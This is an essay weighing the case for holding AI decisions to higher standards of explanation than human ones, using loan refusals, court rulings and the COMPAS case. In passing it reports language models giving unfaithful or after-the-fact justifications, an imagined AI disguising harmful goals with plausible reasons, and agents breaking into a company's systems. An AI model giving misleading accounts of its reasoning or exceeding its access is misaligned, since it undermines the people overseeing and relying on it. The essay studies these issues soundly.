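Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument depends on the principle that we should make important decisions as transparent as we feasibly can, at least when the burden is reasonable. They believe their opponents accept this principle, but Zerilli and colleagues say only that transparency is important, and they warn that explanations can be too long and technical to help anyone. Without the principle, having better access to AI doesn't oblige us to use that access, just as a bank isn't obliged to record its loan officers' every conversation and publish the transcripts just because it could.

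A duty to explain has to come from what a bank owes its applicants. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that people who make decisions about others owe them proper consideration, and that using an automated system sometimes violates this duty. For example, a bank that doesn't know what its model takes into account may be unable to tell whether the model has ignored something important about an applicant. If the bank could easily find out and doesn't, the applicant has a fair complaint.

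*Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives further reasons to scrutinise algorithms more than people. Lawyers can cross-examine a loan officer but not an algorithm. An algorithm also makes the same decision across thousands of similar cases, and a tester can use its scores to find out exactly what would have changed a decision. The paper therefore proposes a right to test algorithms, without requiring companies to reveal the algorithms' inner workings. This argument seems a better basis for a double standard than access alone, because people lose the chance to have the decision-maker cross-examined when an algorithm replaces an official, and testing could make up for that loss.

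Others doubt that there is any general right to an explanation. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions elsewhere in public policy. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right. It is hard to know how rare they are, though, because such decisions will usually go unnoticed if nobody explains them.

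### One refused loan

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use the example of Steve, whose loan application a bank's model refuses. Suppose that the model gave Steve a score of 0.73 and that he needed 0.80. To find out what made the difference, the bank changes one detail of his file at a time and runs the model again. These figures are invented:

| Change to Steve's file | Score | Result |
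|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | Refused |
| Income 10 per cent higher | 0.76 | Refused |
| Credit card debt €2,000 lower | 0.81 | Approved |
| Different postcode | 0.82 | Approved |

Steve needs to know what information the bank used, in case some of it was wrong, and what he could do to get a loan. The bank could tell him that his card debt counted against him and that he would have got the loan if it had been €2,000 lower. Zerilli and colleagues recommend this kind of explanation, and telling Steve the network's weights as well would add nothing useful.

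European law now requires something similar. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* describes how a phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit rating. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people in this position must get an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, but the court suggested that companies could tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, as SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports.

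The ruling is consistent with Zerilli and colleagues' view of what form an explanation should take, but it also requires the explanation to be faithful. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, and if the result it reported to the customer differs from the one it used, it has to account for the one it used. We can ask a loan officer to be honest, but we can't check nearly as precisely whether the officer's stated reasons were the real ones.

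The United States comes closer to a single standard. Its Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) confirmed that lenders who use complex algorithms have to comply too. The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, but that didn't repeal the Act.

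The bank's explanation to Steve is true, but it mentions his debt and leaves out his postcode, which made slightly more difference. The bank might prefer to mention the debt because refusing people over where they live could amount to racial discrimination. Steve can't discover this from his letter, but an auditor could by running the model on many files that differ only in their postcodes and comparing how often it refuses people from different groups.

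*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) proposes using such comparisons to decide when a company should reveal more. If a system's errors fall much more heavily on one group, or are mostly of one kind, such as refusing reliable borrowers, the company would have to justify the pattern or disclose more. Publishing error rates doesn't help applicants cheat or reveal the model to competitors, so companies have little excuse for keeping them secret. But a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the auditor would have to estimate some of the errors.

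Auditors can study a loan officer in much the same way. They can count refusals, or send in pairs of applicants who are alike except for their race. But they can rerun a decision only if a model made it. Auditors of algorithms can reasonably expect better evidence, because it is easy to produce.

Engineers need to know how the model uses an applicant's information, so that they can fix the model and predict where else it will go wrong. Neither the letter nor the audit explains why the postcode matters. Perhaps the bank rarely lent in Steve's area in the past, so the training data contained few people there who had repaid a loan. Deleting the postcode might not fix the model, because it could still work out where people live from the shops they use. The Boeing case applies to the kind of explanation engineers need, which nobody could ask of a loan officer.

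Explainability software doesn't necessarily give engineers what they need. A popular tool called LIME builds a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases like Steve's:

score ≈ b + w₁ × income + w₂ × debt

The weights w₁ and w₂ are supposed to show how much Steve's income and debt mattered. Babic and colleagues object that the weights belong to a different model from the one that refused him, and that they would be different for another applicant. They compare this model to a straight line that touches a curve and stays close to it only near that point. The figures in Steve's table don't have this problem because they come from the bank's actual model, but they don't show how that model works either.

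The dispute over double standards is easier to settle if we consider these three people separately. Zerilli and colleagues are mostly right about Steve, who needs the same kind of answer from an algorithm as from a loan officer. Günther and Kasirzadeh are right about the engineer. When engineers can't get the explanation they need, the bank has to decide whether audits alone make the model safe enough to use.

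### Reasons on demand

When Zerilli and colleagues wrote their paper, it was hard to get anything resembling a reason out of a neural network. Now a bank could have a language model write Steve a polite and persuasive letter in seconds. If AI only has to give the kind of reasons people give, language models already meet the standard.

But reasons that satisfy people are easy to produce. Buckner describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers recorded people talking about their moves as they played the video game Frogger, then trained a system to attach similar remarks to a neural network's moves. The remarks had no direct causal link to how the network chose its moves, but participants liked them better than more accurate accounts. Zerilli and colleagues themselves cite a 1978 study in which people were more willing to let someone push into a photocopier queue if given a reason, even one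 as empty as "because I have to make copies". Language models often leave out what influenced their answers, as the tests with planted hints showed, so we can't treat a fluent letter as evidence of why the bank refused Steve.

Babic and colleagues respond that people deserve a justification instead of an explanation. They point to appeal courts, which review the reasons a trial judge gave without trying to work out the judge's true motives. The bank would then have to show that its decision about Steve was defensible, whatever happened inside the model. They think people should do this moral reasoning and are sceptical of automating it.

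However, one of Babic and colleagues' own examples suggests that justification isn't enough. They imagine a system that allocates donor organs fairly, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. They use the example to show that understanding a system doesn't always make us trust it, but it also shows why we need explanations. The hospital could give a sensible medical justification for nearly every decision, and nobody would learn about the cars unless they looked inside the system or happened to test for them. Babic and colleagues also accept that an appeal court would care about a trial judge's motives if there were evidence of a bribe. A justification is only reassuring if we have some reason to think that nothing like the bribe or the sports car influenced the decision.

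In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) argues that we should want explanations even if we care only about results. Adding a more accurate AI system to an organisation can make the organisation's decisions worse overall, because people find it hard to oversee the system or to hold anyone accountable. Buijsman therefore advises against systems that make the decisions and leave people to check them. An opaque system could still help with important decisions, as long as people can explain the decisions they reach with it.

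That puts the duty to explain on the institution instead of the model. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, likewise thinks we should expect the people who use an AI system to be able to explain their decisions. Müller thinks we shouldn't expect the system to explain its own reasoning, because that would take more moral autonomy than we currently attribute to AI. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) discusses an argument that those who govern people through algorithms owe them reasons good enough to show that their authority is legitimate.

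On this view, a language model could still draft the letter to Steve, but the bank would have to vouch for it. If the letter gives his card debt as the reason for the refusal, and he pays off €2,000 and applies again with nothing else changed, the bank should either approve the loan or admit that its explanation was incomplete.

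## Why do we trust people whose minds we cannot inspect?

Pichai and Altman's comparison assumes that we reasonably rely on people although nobody can fully explain them. We do, because we have grounds for trusting a doctor or a judge that don't depend on understanding their brains. Philosophers have pointed mainly to people's likeness to one another, their efforts to live up to the reasons they give, and the institutions they work in. The comparison excuses unexplained AI only if AI offers these grounds too, or equally good ones.

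### Familiar and unfamiliar minds

If you swing a bat at someone's eyes, they will usually duck. Few people could describe the brain process behind this, but everyone can rely on it because it works in much the same way in nearly everybody. *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics* (Hill, 2024) argues that the hidden processes behind human decisions are generally like this. They evolved over a long time in similar environments, so they are stable, fairly uniform and comparatively safe. The hidden processes of AI systems vary with the data, programming and goals, and they change quickly. Hill doesn't dispute Zerilli and colleagues' claim that AI can be as transparent as people, but argues that AI is opaque in a different and more dangerous way.

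Hill's extreme case is an AI that finds a strange way to carry out its instructions and turns the universe into paper clips. Nothing hidden in a human manager's brain would lead to that decision. Such an AI might also give plausible reasons for what it did, so being able to give reasons as well as people do would only help disguise the danger.

More ordinary mistakes also fit Hill's description. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Adams, 2023) discusses a model that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the training data, but only because hospitals had sent patients with asthma to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved more of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would send home some of the people who most needed treatment. Buijsman mentions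 that Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. Doctors and drivers make plenty of mistakes, but their colleagues and passengers know roughly which ones to watch for.

Hill also says that people are racist in predictable ways, whereas AI may discriminate, and hide it, in new ways. Zerilli and colleagues suggest that mandatory software upgrades could deal with biased AI, much as continuing education deals with out-of-date professionals, but an upgrade only corrects a bias that somebody has found.

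Hill's claim that nothing in our hidden processes would lead us to destroy humanity is too generous to people, since governments have built nuclear arsenals and threatened to use them. We are safe from most dangerous individuals partly because they can't do much damage alone, which has little to do with how their minds work.

Our similarity to other people also tells us less about them than we tend to think. People subject to the same hidden influence are often all unaware of it. In the job application study, outsiders made much the same mistakes as the women who had read the file. Similarity therefore helps us predict that people will duck, but it helps much less in predicting whether a recruiter will mark someone down for an accent.

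Hill's argument doesn't rest on a preference for our own species. If new kinds of humans appeared who changed as fast as AI, grew up in equally varied environments and might be just as indifferent to our concerns, Hill thinks we shouldn't entrust decisions to them either. Hill also accepts that there might be no relevant difference between AI and people if there were only one kind of AI, it changed as slowly as we do, and we had watched it long enough to find it as predictable as people.

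Language models already meet some of these conditions. They learned from human writing, and *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that their morality converges across models. Copies of a single model have identical weights, so they are far more alike than any group of people. Researchers can therefore learn about millions of copies by studying one, but every copy is also liable to make the same mistake.

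An AI that learns from human text doesn't necessarily work the way a person does. Claude doesn't add the way people are taught to, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face followed some human rules but not others. This partial resemblance to people is hard to rely on because nobody knows in advance where it will fail.

Stability is the condition that AI most clearly fails to meet. Companies replace their models every few months, and a model's good behaviour is weaker evidence about its successor than a colleague's is about how that colleague will behave next year. A developer could instead keep one model unchanged for a decade and let outsiders study it, but would have to give up the profits from newer models. AI can't share our bodies or our evolutionary history, but on Hill's account these matter only because they have made us predictable and comparatively safe. AI therefore lacks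 part of this ground for trust at present, but could in principle acquire it.

### Living up to a stated reason

Most experiments on confabulation test whether the reason a person gives is what caused the decision. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) focuses more on what the person does afterwards. If a recruiter rejects an applicant for lack of work experience, then hires someone with just as little, colleagues will object to the inconsistency rather than simply accept it. People learn from childhood to expect such criticism, so they tend to act on the reasons they have given, which can make a reason true later even if it was false when they gave it.

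On a view philosophers call mindshaping, someone who says "I believe the shop is closed" reports a mental state and also takes on a commitment. They commit to saying so if asked, to denying that the shop is open, and to not going there to shop.

Peters draws on the same kind of experiment that critics use to show how little people know about themselves. People who had explained why they chose a face they had not chosen went on to choose that face when researchers later showed them the same pair. In a study by Strandberg and colleagues, people rated a political statement, and researchers then falsely told some of them that they had supported the opposite view. Many didn't notice and defended that view. The change in their views was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

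These results show that people stick to a position they have defended, but not that they go on to apply the particular reason they gave. The man who said he liked earrings might keep choosing the same woman's photograph without preferring earrings on anyone else, and only a general preference for earrings would make his other choices predictable.

Peters also infers that people live up to their stated reasons fairly well, because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. This is weaker evidence, since rejected applicants don't see one another's files and can rarely tell whether a recruiter is being inconsistent. A recruiter can also apply the stated reason while acting on a hidden one, for example by rejecting everyone who lacks experience and then, among the experienced, preferring those without a foreign accent.

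Peters also argues that an expert, such as a doctor, who once applied a rule step by step may later apply it at a glance and be unable to say what it was. The judgement is then opaque even to the expert, but it developed from reasons that teachers and colleagues could criticise. Peters accepts that people absorb prejudices in the same way, and claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than AI decisions, which is enough to refute the view that they never are.

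Peters had in mind pairs of AI systems, in which one makes decisions and another, such as LIME, explains them. Suppose the first system uses ethnicity to predict who will reoffend, but the second wrongly reports that it uses age, because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The report doesn't affect the first system's decisions, so it stays wrong until a programmer corrects it. A human official who wrongly claimed to use age could start using it, which would make the claim true. Peters doubts that anyone would want to make the first system follow the second's simpler explanations, because it would lose the accuracy that made it worth using.

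Peters published this shortly before the release of ChatGPT. In a chatbot, one network produces both the decision and the explanation, and what it has already written influences what it writes next. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which researchers told models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. The models had not settled on an option at that point, since every run had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state. But once a choice appeared in the conversation, a model's later preference followed it about 99 per cent of the time, and so did its explanations.

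Models also seem to treat their own answers differently from other models' answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model was more likely to stick to its first answer if it could see that answer. The effect disappeared when researchers told the model that the answer came from another model. It then changed the answer 33.2 per cent of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference. The paper treats this attachment as an irrational bias, but people who want to seem consistent have a similar bias, which is part of what makes them predictable.

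A model is harder to trick about its choice than a person, at least while the record is in front of it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a small trial in which researchers told DeepSeek-V3 that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. The model caught 99 of 100 such switches. In the one it missed, it had called an answer unhelpful and repetitive, then praised the same answer as focused and clear.

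For a language model, this kind of commitment normally ends with the conversation. A loan officer who tells Steve that his card debt was the problem remembers saying so when the next applicant comes in. A model that handles the next application in a new conversation has no record of what it told Steve unless the bank supplies one. Developers need stored records or training to make a model consistent across conversations.

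Some developers now train models to follow a constitution, a written list of principles. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which a model drafts an answer, checks it against each principle and revises it, leaving a record that people can read. During training, each prompt came with principles drawn at random from a large pool, so the model would learn to apply principles in general instead of memorising one set. Other models judged whether the revision improved on the draft.

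*Self-CTRL* (2026) comes closer to what Peters describes, because its training rewards a model for agreement between its stated principles and its behaviour. Developers can use it to adjust the statements, the behaviour or both. All three versions increased agreement, including on principles and types of request that the training hadn't covered. However, a model whose stated policy is to refuse every request, and which does so, counts as perfectly consistent. Likewise, an official who openly despises foreigners and treats them accordingly is predictable.

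People learn to keep their word from parents, teachers and critics, but where the habit came from matters less than whether it holds in new situations when nobody is correcting it. The same applies to a model trained by its developer, even if this could be called regulation by the developer rather than self-regulation. That description fits the approach in *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026), which turns a constitution into separate scores that developers can weight up or down, for instance to make a model less inclined to flatter users.

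So far, the values that models state often don't match how they respond. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared the values that models endorsed with the responses they then wrote. Models frequently endorsed benevolence, but their responses matched that endorsement little better than chance. Reasoning for longer before answering made the match worse for nearly all values. This is a reason for caution about methods that rely on written reflection, since a model can write thoughtfully about its principles and then depart from them.

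*Alignment Revisited* (2025) gives an example from dating advice. GPT favoured the more attractive candidate when the person choosing a partner was a man, and the richer one when it was a woman. Its justification was that people look for partners similar to themselves, with no mention of gender. *Explainability Through Systematicity* argues that explaining decisions one at a time is not enough, however principled each explanation may be. We also want the principles to be few and to fit together, because otherwise an AI could invent a respectable principle for any decision without those principles constraining what it decides.

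People may not be much better than models at living by their values. *Knowing But Not Doing* found that the values people and models reported only weakly matched the values they acted on. This doesn't refute Peters, because claiming to value kindness commits a person to very little. Saying "I turned you down because of your debt" commits the speaker to something far more definite, and others can tell when the speaker breaks that commitment. A fair comparison of people and models would test commitments of that kind.

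Some philosophers think AI could never be guided by reasons. Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even an AI that accurately predicted a good judge's rulings would be unfit to replace the judge, because it would derive them from correlations such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. We can't assume that a trained network contains only such correlations. Claude got from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, which was a step in an inference and not just a pattern of syntax. Taking such a step is much less than being guided by a legal principle, but it makes the claim that AI could never be guided by reasons hard to defend. Fleig-Goldstein (2025), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, sets out conditions under which an AI system would have real commitments to norms, and argues that researchers could test for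 them.

The paired systems Peters described therefore lack self-regulation by design. Language models have a weak form of it that training can strengthen, but nobody has yet made it dependable. A separate question is whether an AI system could also be accountable for breaking its word, as the recruiter is.

### Courts, colleagues and appeals

Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher at McGill University, argued in 2021 that the comparison between minds and neural networks has an "atomistic bias" because it compares a single brain with a single network and leaves out the institutions people work within. A judge may be prejudiced or mistaken about their own motives, but the court hears both sides, the judge has to give reasons, and the losing party can appeal. Maclure thinks that such procedures make up for much of what individual minds get wrong or can't explain, and that opaque AI has no comparable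 safeguards.

Maclure's case for explanation rests on public reason, which is roughly the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that those who exercise power over others must be able to justify it with reasons that people of differing moral and religious views could accept. Binns (2017) had already applied the idea to algorithms in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*. Maclure concludes that the law should oblige organisations to show that they can explain and justify any automated decision that affects people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. The duty falls on the organisation, as it does on a court or a ministry. More interpretable AI would be one way to fulfil it, but Maclure thinks social and institutional remedies are often more trustworthy than technical ones.

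This fits the way we rely on professionals. Clients often follow a solicitor's advice without asking for everything that went into it. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* points out that they can do so because solicitors must meet standards of competence and independence and be ready to justify the advice if asked. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) observes that bureaucracies, too, create new kinds of opacity, and that societies responded by developing further institutions to monitor and audit them.

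Adams argues that social surroundings can explain a decision even when the person who made it can't. If a doctor can't account for a hunch, we may still be able to trace it to medical training or the customs of the hospital. Adams thinks this is not true of AI. The pneumonia model suggests otherwise, because its strange rule about asthma can be explained by how hospitals had treated patients with asthma. But the model had no colleagues who shared its training and would have recognised the mistake.

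In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Slosser and Olsen (2025) argue that when a public authority explains a decision, the law requires the authority's justification, not the private motives of the official who signed the letter. They argue that an AI without motives could supply that justification just as well. They add that people's habit of inventing explanations for their own behaviour is one of the main reasons we have reviewable decisions.

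Review procedures do exist because people are unreliable. But requiring a justification protects people only if it limits what the authority can do, and it doesn't limit a system that can write a good justification for either outcome. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who criticize Slosser and Olsen, say that administrative law requires reasons the decision-maker actually considered. Software that explains decisions afterwards doesn't meet this requirement. According to Savulescu, Babic and Cohen, such software is presented as giving the reasons that led the system to its result, but at most it gives reasons that would justify that result.

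Michael Da Silva, who writes about health law, accepts Maclure's emphasis on institutions but uses it to argue against the demand for explainable AI. If institutions can make up for the opacity of doctors, he says, they can do the same for the opacity of medical AI. Many such institutions already exist. In countries such as Britain, Canada and the United States, a new tool typically goes through clinical trials with performance targets at each stage, often overseen by an ethics board. If it counts as a medical device, a regulator reviews its safety and effectiveness. Public health systems may then assess whether it is worth paying for, and doctors who use it have to follow professional guidelines and can be sued if they are careless.

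Da Silva reads Maclure's requirement in two ways. It may mean that decisions must rest on knowledge of how the AI works. Medicine has never met that standard. Doctors prescribe lithium and paracetamol without knowing exactly how they work, and patients who consent to treatment are told about its risks, benefits and alternatives, not its mechanism. The requirement may instead mean that there must be good public reasons for allowing the AI into medicine. Trials and reviews can provide those reasons even if the AI remains opaque.

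Da Silva imagines a diagnostic tool that has proved safe and effective in varied populations, continues to do well on new data and leads to better health than the average doctor's advice. An explainability program then gives a bizarre account of which facts about patients influenced the tool. Da Silva would investigate the oddity but keep the tool on the market. Peters, a leading critic of the equal opacity argument, takes a similar view of science. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters 2024) argues that we can trust results from opaque AI without full transparency, because research done entirely by people also leaves some uncertainty.

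Da Silva's reply is convincing for a tool that helps to diagnose or treat someone who has agreed to it, within limits that Da Silva accepts. Da Silva means the reply to cover at least lower-risk tools, and wants regular outside audits and, for now, stricter evidence before approval of tools that continue learning. The comparison with drugs is weakest for tools that continue learning, because an update may change the model, while lithium remains the same substance that researchers tested. Hill's worry about stability therefore applies again.

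The reply is less convincing when an institution refuses someone something. Da Silva believes that opaque AI could even help to ration care, provided that the public knows the reasons for the policy and patients can appeal. But a patient whom a model has placed low on a waiting list needs to know what to appeal against. Buijsman notes that people can challenge a factual mistake, such as the wrong age, if they have access to the data, but they can challenge the reasoning only if they know what it was. Even if trials show that the model is right on average, they may not give this patient anything to dispute.

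Members of the public seem to want explanations more in some settings than in others. In two citizens' juries described in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, jurors saw little need for AI to explain a stroke diagnosis, partly because doctors don't normally explain theirs. In cases outside healthcare, they stressed that people need explanations so they can improve their prospects.

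Institutions are the easiest of these grounds to provide for AI. Medicine already has many of them, and legislators could create them elsewhere without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. Companies seem unlikely to create them unprompted. Maclure and Morin-Martel (2025) observe in *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn* that organisations have adopted many voluntary codes of AI ethics with little apparent effect on their practice, and argue that such principles need to be backed by binding law.

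However, legislators can't add AI to existing institutions and expect the old checks to work, because those checks depend on people who may not know when to trust the AI. In one study that Buijsman reviews, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Those without AI advice got 55.5 per cent right, while those advised by a system that was 86 per cent accurate got 53.9 per cent, largely because they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of the cases where they disagreed with the system. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates, and those helped by a system that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because the better system made them less careful.

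Standard explanations, such as a list of the factors that mattered most, have generally done little to improve these results. In a few studies, people relied less on wrong answers when researchers designed the explanation to make that task easy to check.

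## Does it matter that AI systems are owned?

Pelley had asked Pichai why Google would release a system that it doesn't fully understand. In a blog post that week, the linguist Emily Bender called Pichai's remark about the human mind a "rhetorical sleight of hand" and asked why our understanding of psychology or neurobiology should be relevant, AIwire reported. Pelley was asking about a choice Google had made, since it owned the chatbot, Bard, and decided when to release it. In Bender's view, no discovery about the brain could affect whether that choice was a good one.

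According to Fox News, Bender's post also said that people who promote AI in this way are either "trying to evade accountability" or trying to sell their system as something mysterious and autonomous. Pichai may have had neither aim, but the objection doesn't depend on his motives.

The argument depends on the claim that companies don't turn people loose on society, which isn't quite true. A security firm that posts a guard outside a nightclub is paid to put a mind it can't explain among the public. So Pichai's comparison has some relevance, since it shows that supplying something unexplained isn't always wrong. But if the guard hurt someone, the firm would have to explain how it had chosen, trained and supervised the guard, and couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody understands the brain.

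A company that owns a model can examine it freely and prevent everyone else from doing so. The firm doesn't own the guard, so it can't open his head or stop a court from questioning him.

### What had Google's model read?

The same broadcast shows how much this control can matter. Pelley told viewers that one of Google's AI programs had adapted on its own when someone prompted it in Bengali, a language he said it was not trained to know. The program was PaLM, the language model behind Bard. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team whom Google had fired, looked up Google's paper on PaLM. It listed Bengali as 0.026 per cent of the training data, BuzzFeed News reported. Mitchell (2023) tweeted that the broadcast's claim "appears to be a lie".

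PaLM's training data came to 780 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so even 0.026 per cent of it is a lot of text. If the share refers to tokens, PaLM was trained on about 200 million tokens of Bengali.

Google answered that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Its spokesman said that PaLM had been trained only to complete sentences in many languages and had learned to translate by itself. Pichai had gone further at Google's 2022 developer conference, saying that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations.

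A month after the broadcast, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) reported what was in the data. Cherry and Foster worked at Google. The researchers first used a program to label the language of each word, and picked out passages containing a run of English and a run of another language. A second program then turned each sentence in those passages into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to sentences with the same meaning, whatever their language. If the lists for an English sentence and a Bengali one, for example, were close enough, the researchers counted the pair as a translation.

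They found 43,046 English–Bengali pairs, along with more than 800,000 documents or fragments in Bengali alone. Across 44 languages they found over 30 million pairs. An automatic search like this will include some false matches, but it is very unlikely that all 43,000 are false, so Pichai's statement to the conference was wrong. This doesn't mean anyone lied, because the pairs had got into the data by accident and no person could read 780 billion tokens. But Google had the data and could have searched it before telling the public what it didn't contain.

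Briakou and colleagues tested how much those pairs contribute to PaLM's ability to translate by training small versions of the model with and without them. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches one by a person. For common languages such as French and German, removing the pairs lowered the score of a model with a billion weights by 7.4 points when it translated into English without examples. For a model eight times larger, the drop was typically 2 or 3 points. The researchers didn't retrain PaLM itself, which had 540 billion weights, but the trend suggests that it relied on ready-made translations even less. Google therefore had some reason to be impressed. Mitchell was right about what was in the training data, but that doesn't fully explain how PaLM translates.

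In a note on the blog post, *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*, Bjarnason (2023) highlighted Bender's more general point that if you create ignorance about the training data, the system's performance will of course be surprising. Mitchell (2024), in *Oversight of AI*, written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, described how such ignorance comes about. AI researchers give most of their attention to models and very little to data, and they have no standard practice for measuring what a dataset contains. Mitchell added that companies reward staff for launching products, but "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist".

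Mitchell gave an example from 2015 of how far the data alone can explain a model's behaviour. A system that Mitchell had built was shown photographs of an oil depot explosion that had injured dozens of people, and it generated a comment about how great it was. Its training data was full of cheerful comments, and nobody had to study the inside of the network to discover that this was the cause.

No explanation of this kind is available for people, because nobody has a copy of everything a person has read and heard, but a developer can have a copy of all the data a model was trained on. The data won't explain everything, and Mitchell accepts that researchers disagree about whether models can produce things unlike anything in their data. But it makes this part of a model's behavior much easier to explain than the brain's, if the model's owner examines the data or lets others examine it.

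### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

In a paper summarised by Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity. Complexity makes algorithms opaque even to experts, because the algorithms work in ways that don't match how people think.

All three could apply to Steve, whose bank used a model to refuse him a loan. The bank may decline to tell him what the model takes into account. If it gave him the code, he probably couldn't read it, though an auditor could. And if the model is a large neural network, the auditor might read every line of code without learning why the model treats Steve's postcode as it does. The bank can end the secrecy by disclosing what the model takes into account, and Steve can find an expert to read the code, but only research can explain a model that complex.

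Pichai and Altman's comparison is about complexity alone. A company can also keep the details of its AI system secret, which no company does with the brain. If the bank won't tell Steve which facts it used, it can't justify that by pointing out that nobody understands loan officers' brains.

Steve can't easily tell which of these obstacles he faces. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* observes that complexity and trade secrecy differ in law but have a similar effect, since both prevent the people affected from seeing whether a decision had acceptable reasons. Cofone and Strandburg argue that complexity gives companies an excuse to withhold information that they could disclose and that people would understand, such as what a system is supposed to predict and what data went into it.

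Cofone and Strandburg explain the temptation as a principal–agent problem, which arises when one party acts for another who can't see how well the job is being done. A car owner (the principal) has this problem with a mechanic (the agent) who says that the brakes need replacing. They treat the public as the principal and the companies and agencies that make important decisions by algorithm as its agents. Although a bank works for its shareholders, they count it as an agent of the public because the law gives banks, employers and landlords duties towards the public, such as not discriminating, and the public can't watch them carry those duties out.

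The bank's interests in how the model is designed differ from the public's. The bank loses money when a borrower doesn't repay, but only a little profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid, even though that applicant may lose a house. So it has good reason to spend money on preventing bad loans and much less reason to spend it on preventing bad refusals. Its interests also differ from the public's over disclosing faults, because the bank bears the cost and other people get most of the benefit.

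An owner may even choose how complex its model is. Cofone and Strandburg point out that simpler, more explainable models often perform nearly as well as opaque ones, so a bank that picks an opaque model has partly decided what Steve can find out. This point is strong for credit scoring but weak for chatbots, since nobody knows how to build a simple model that can do what a chatbot does.

Companies usually defend secrecy by saying that people would cheat if they knew the rules. Cofone and Strandburg reply that disclosure invites cheating only if the system relies on a loose stand-in for what it is meant to measure, and people can change that stand-in with little effort or expense and without becoming more deserving. If Steve learns that his card debt counted against him and pays it off, he hasn't cheated, because he is now a safer borrower.

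The other defence is trade secrecy, which is supposed to let inventors recover what they spent before rivals copy them. The secrecy is normally limited because a rival can buy the product and take it apart. Nobody can do that with a scoring system whose results are scattered among thousands of strangers, so the secret can last much longer than the investment justifies. The defence is even weaker when a government has paid for the system's development, because the developer already has its money.

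Some secrets are worth keeping. Publishing a powerful model's weights, for instance, would let people train away its safeguards. But a good reason not to publish something seldom justifies withholding it entirely. Mitchell warned the senators that companies asked about their training data like to discuss the dangers of publishing it, when they could show it to a few trusted people under a confidentiality agreement. Cofone and Strandburg likewise want different disclosures for applicants, competitors and regulators. Their argument is about incentives, and it doesn't establish how often owners abuse secrecy, which is hard to measure because secrecy hides the abuse.

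### When the owner won't say

The best-known American case on such secrecy is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned this when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

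Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because Northpointe, the company that owned COMPAS, treated how it weighed each factor as a trade secret. The court rejected his appeal, reasoning that he could check the facts behind the scores, which came from his own answers and his criminal record, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it said judges must not let such a score decide a sentence, and it ordered future reports to carry written warnings, including one that the company had not revealed how it calculated the scores. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

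Judges learn from the warning that they don't know how the tool works, so they have a reason to be cautious but don't know what to be cautious about. Loomis could check whether the tool had his age right, but not whether it gave his age too much weight.

This was almost entirely secrecy in Burrell's sense. The computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that a simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. So the task didn't require anything too complex to explain, whatever was inside COMPAS. Northpointe could have told Loomis how much weight its software gave to his age, whereas no neuroscientist could have told him how much weight the judge's brain gave it.

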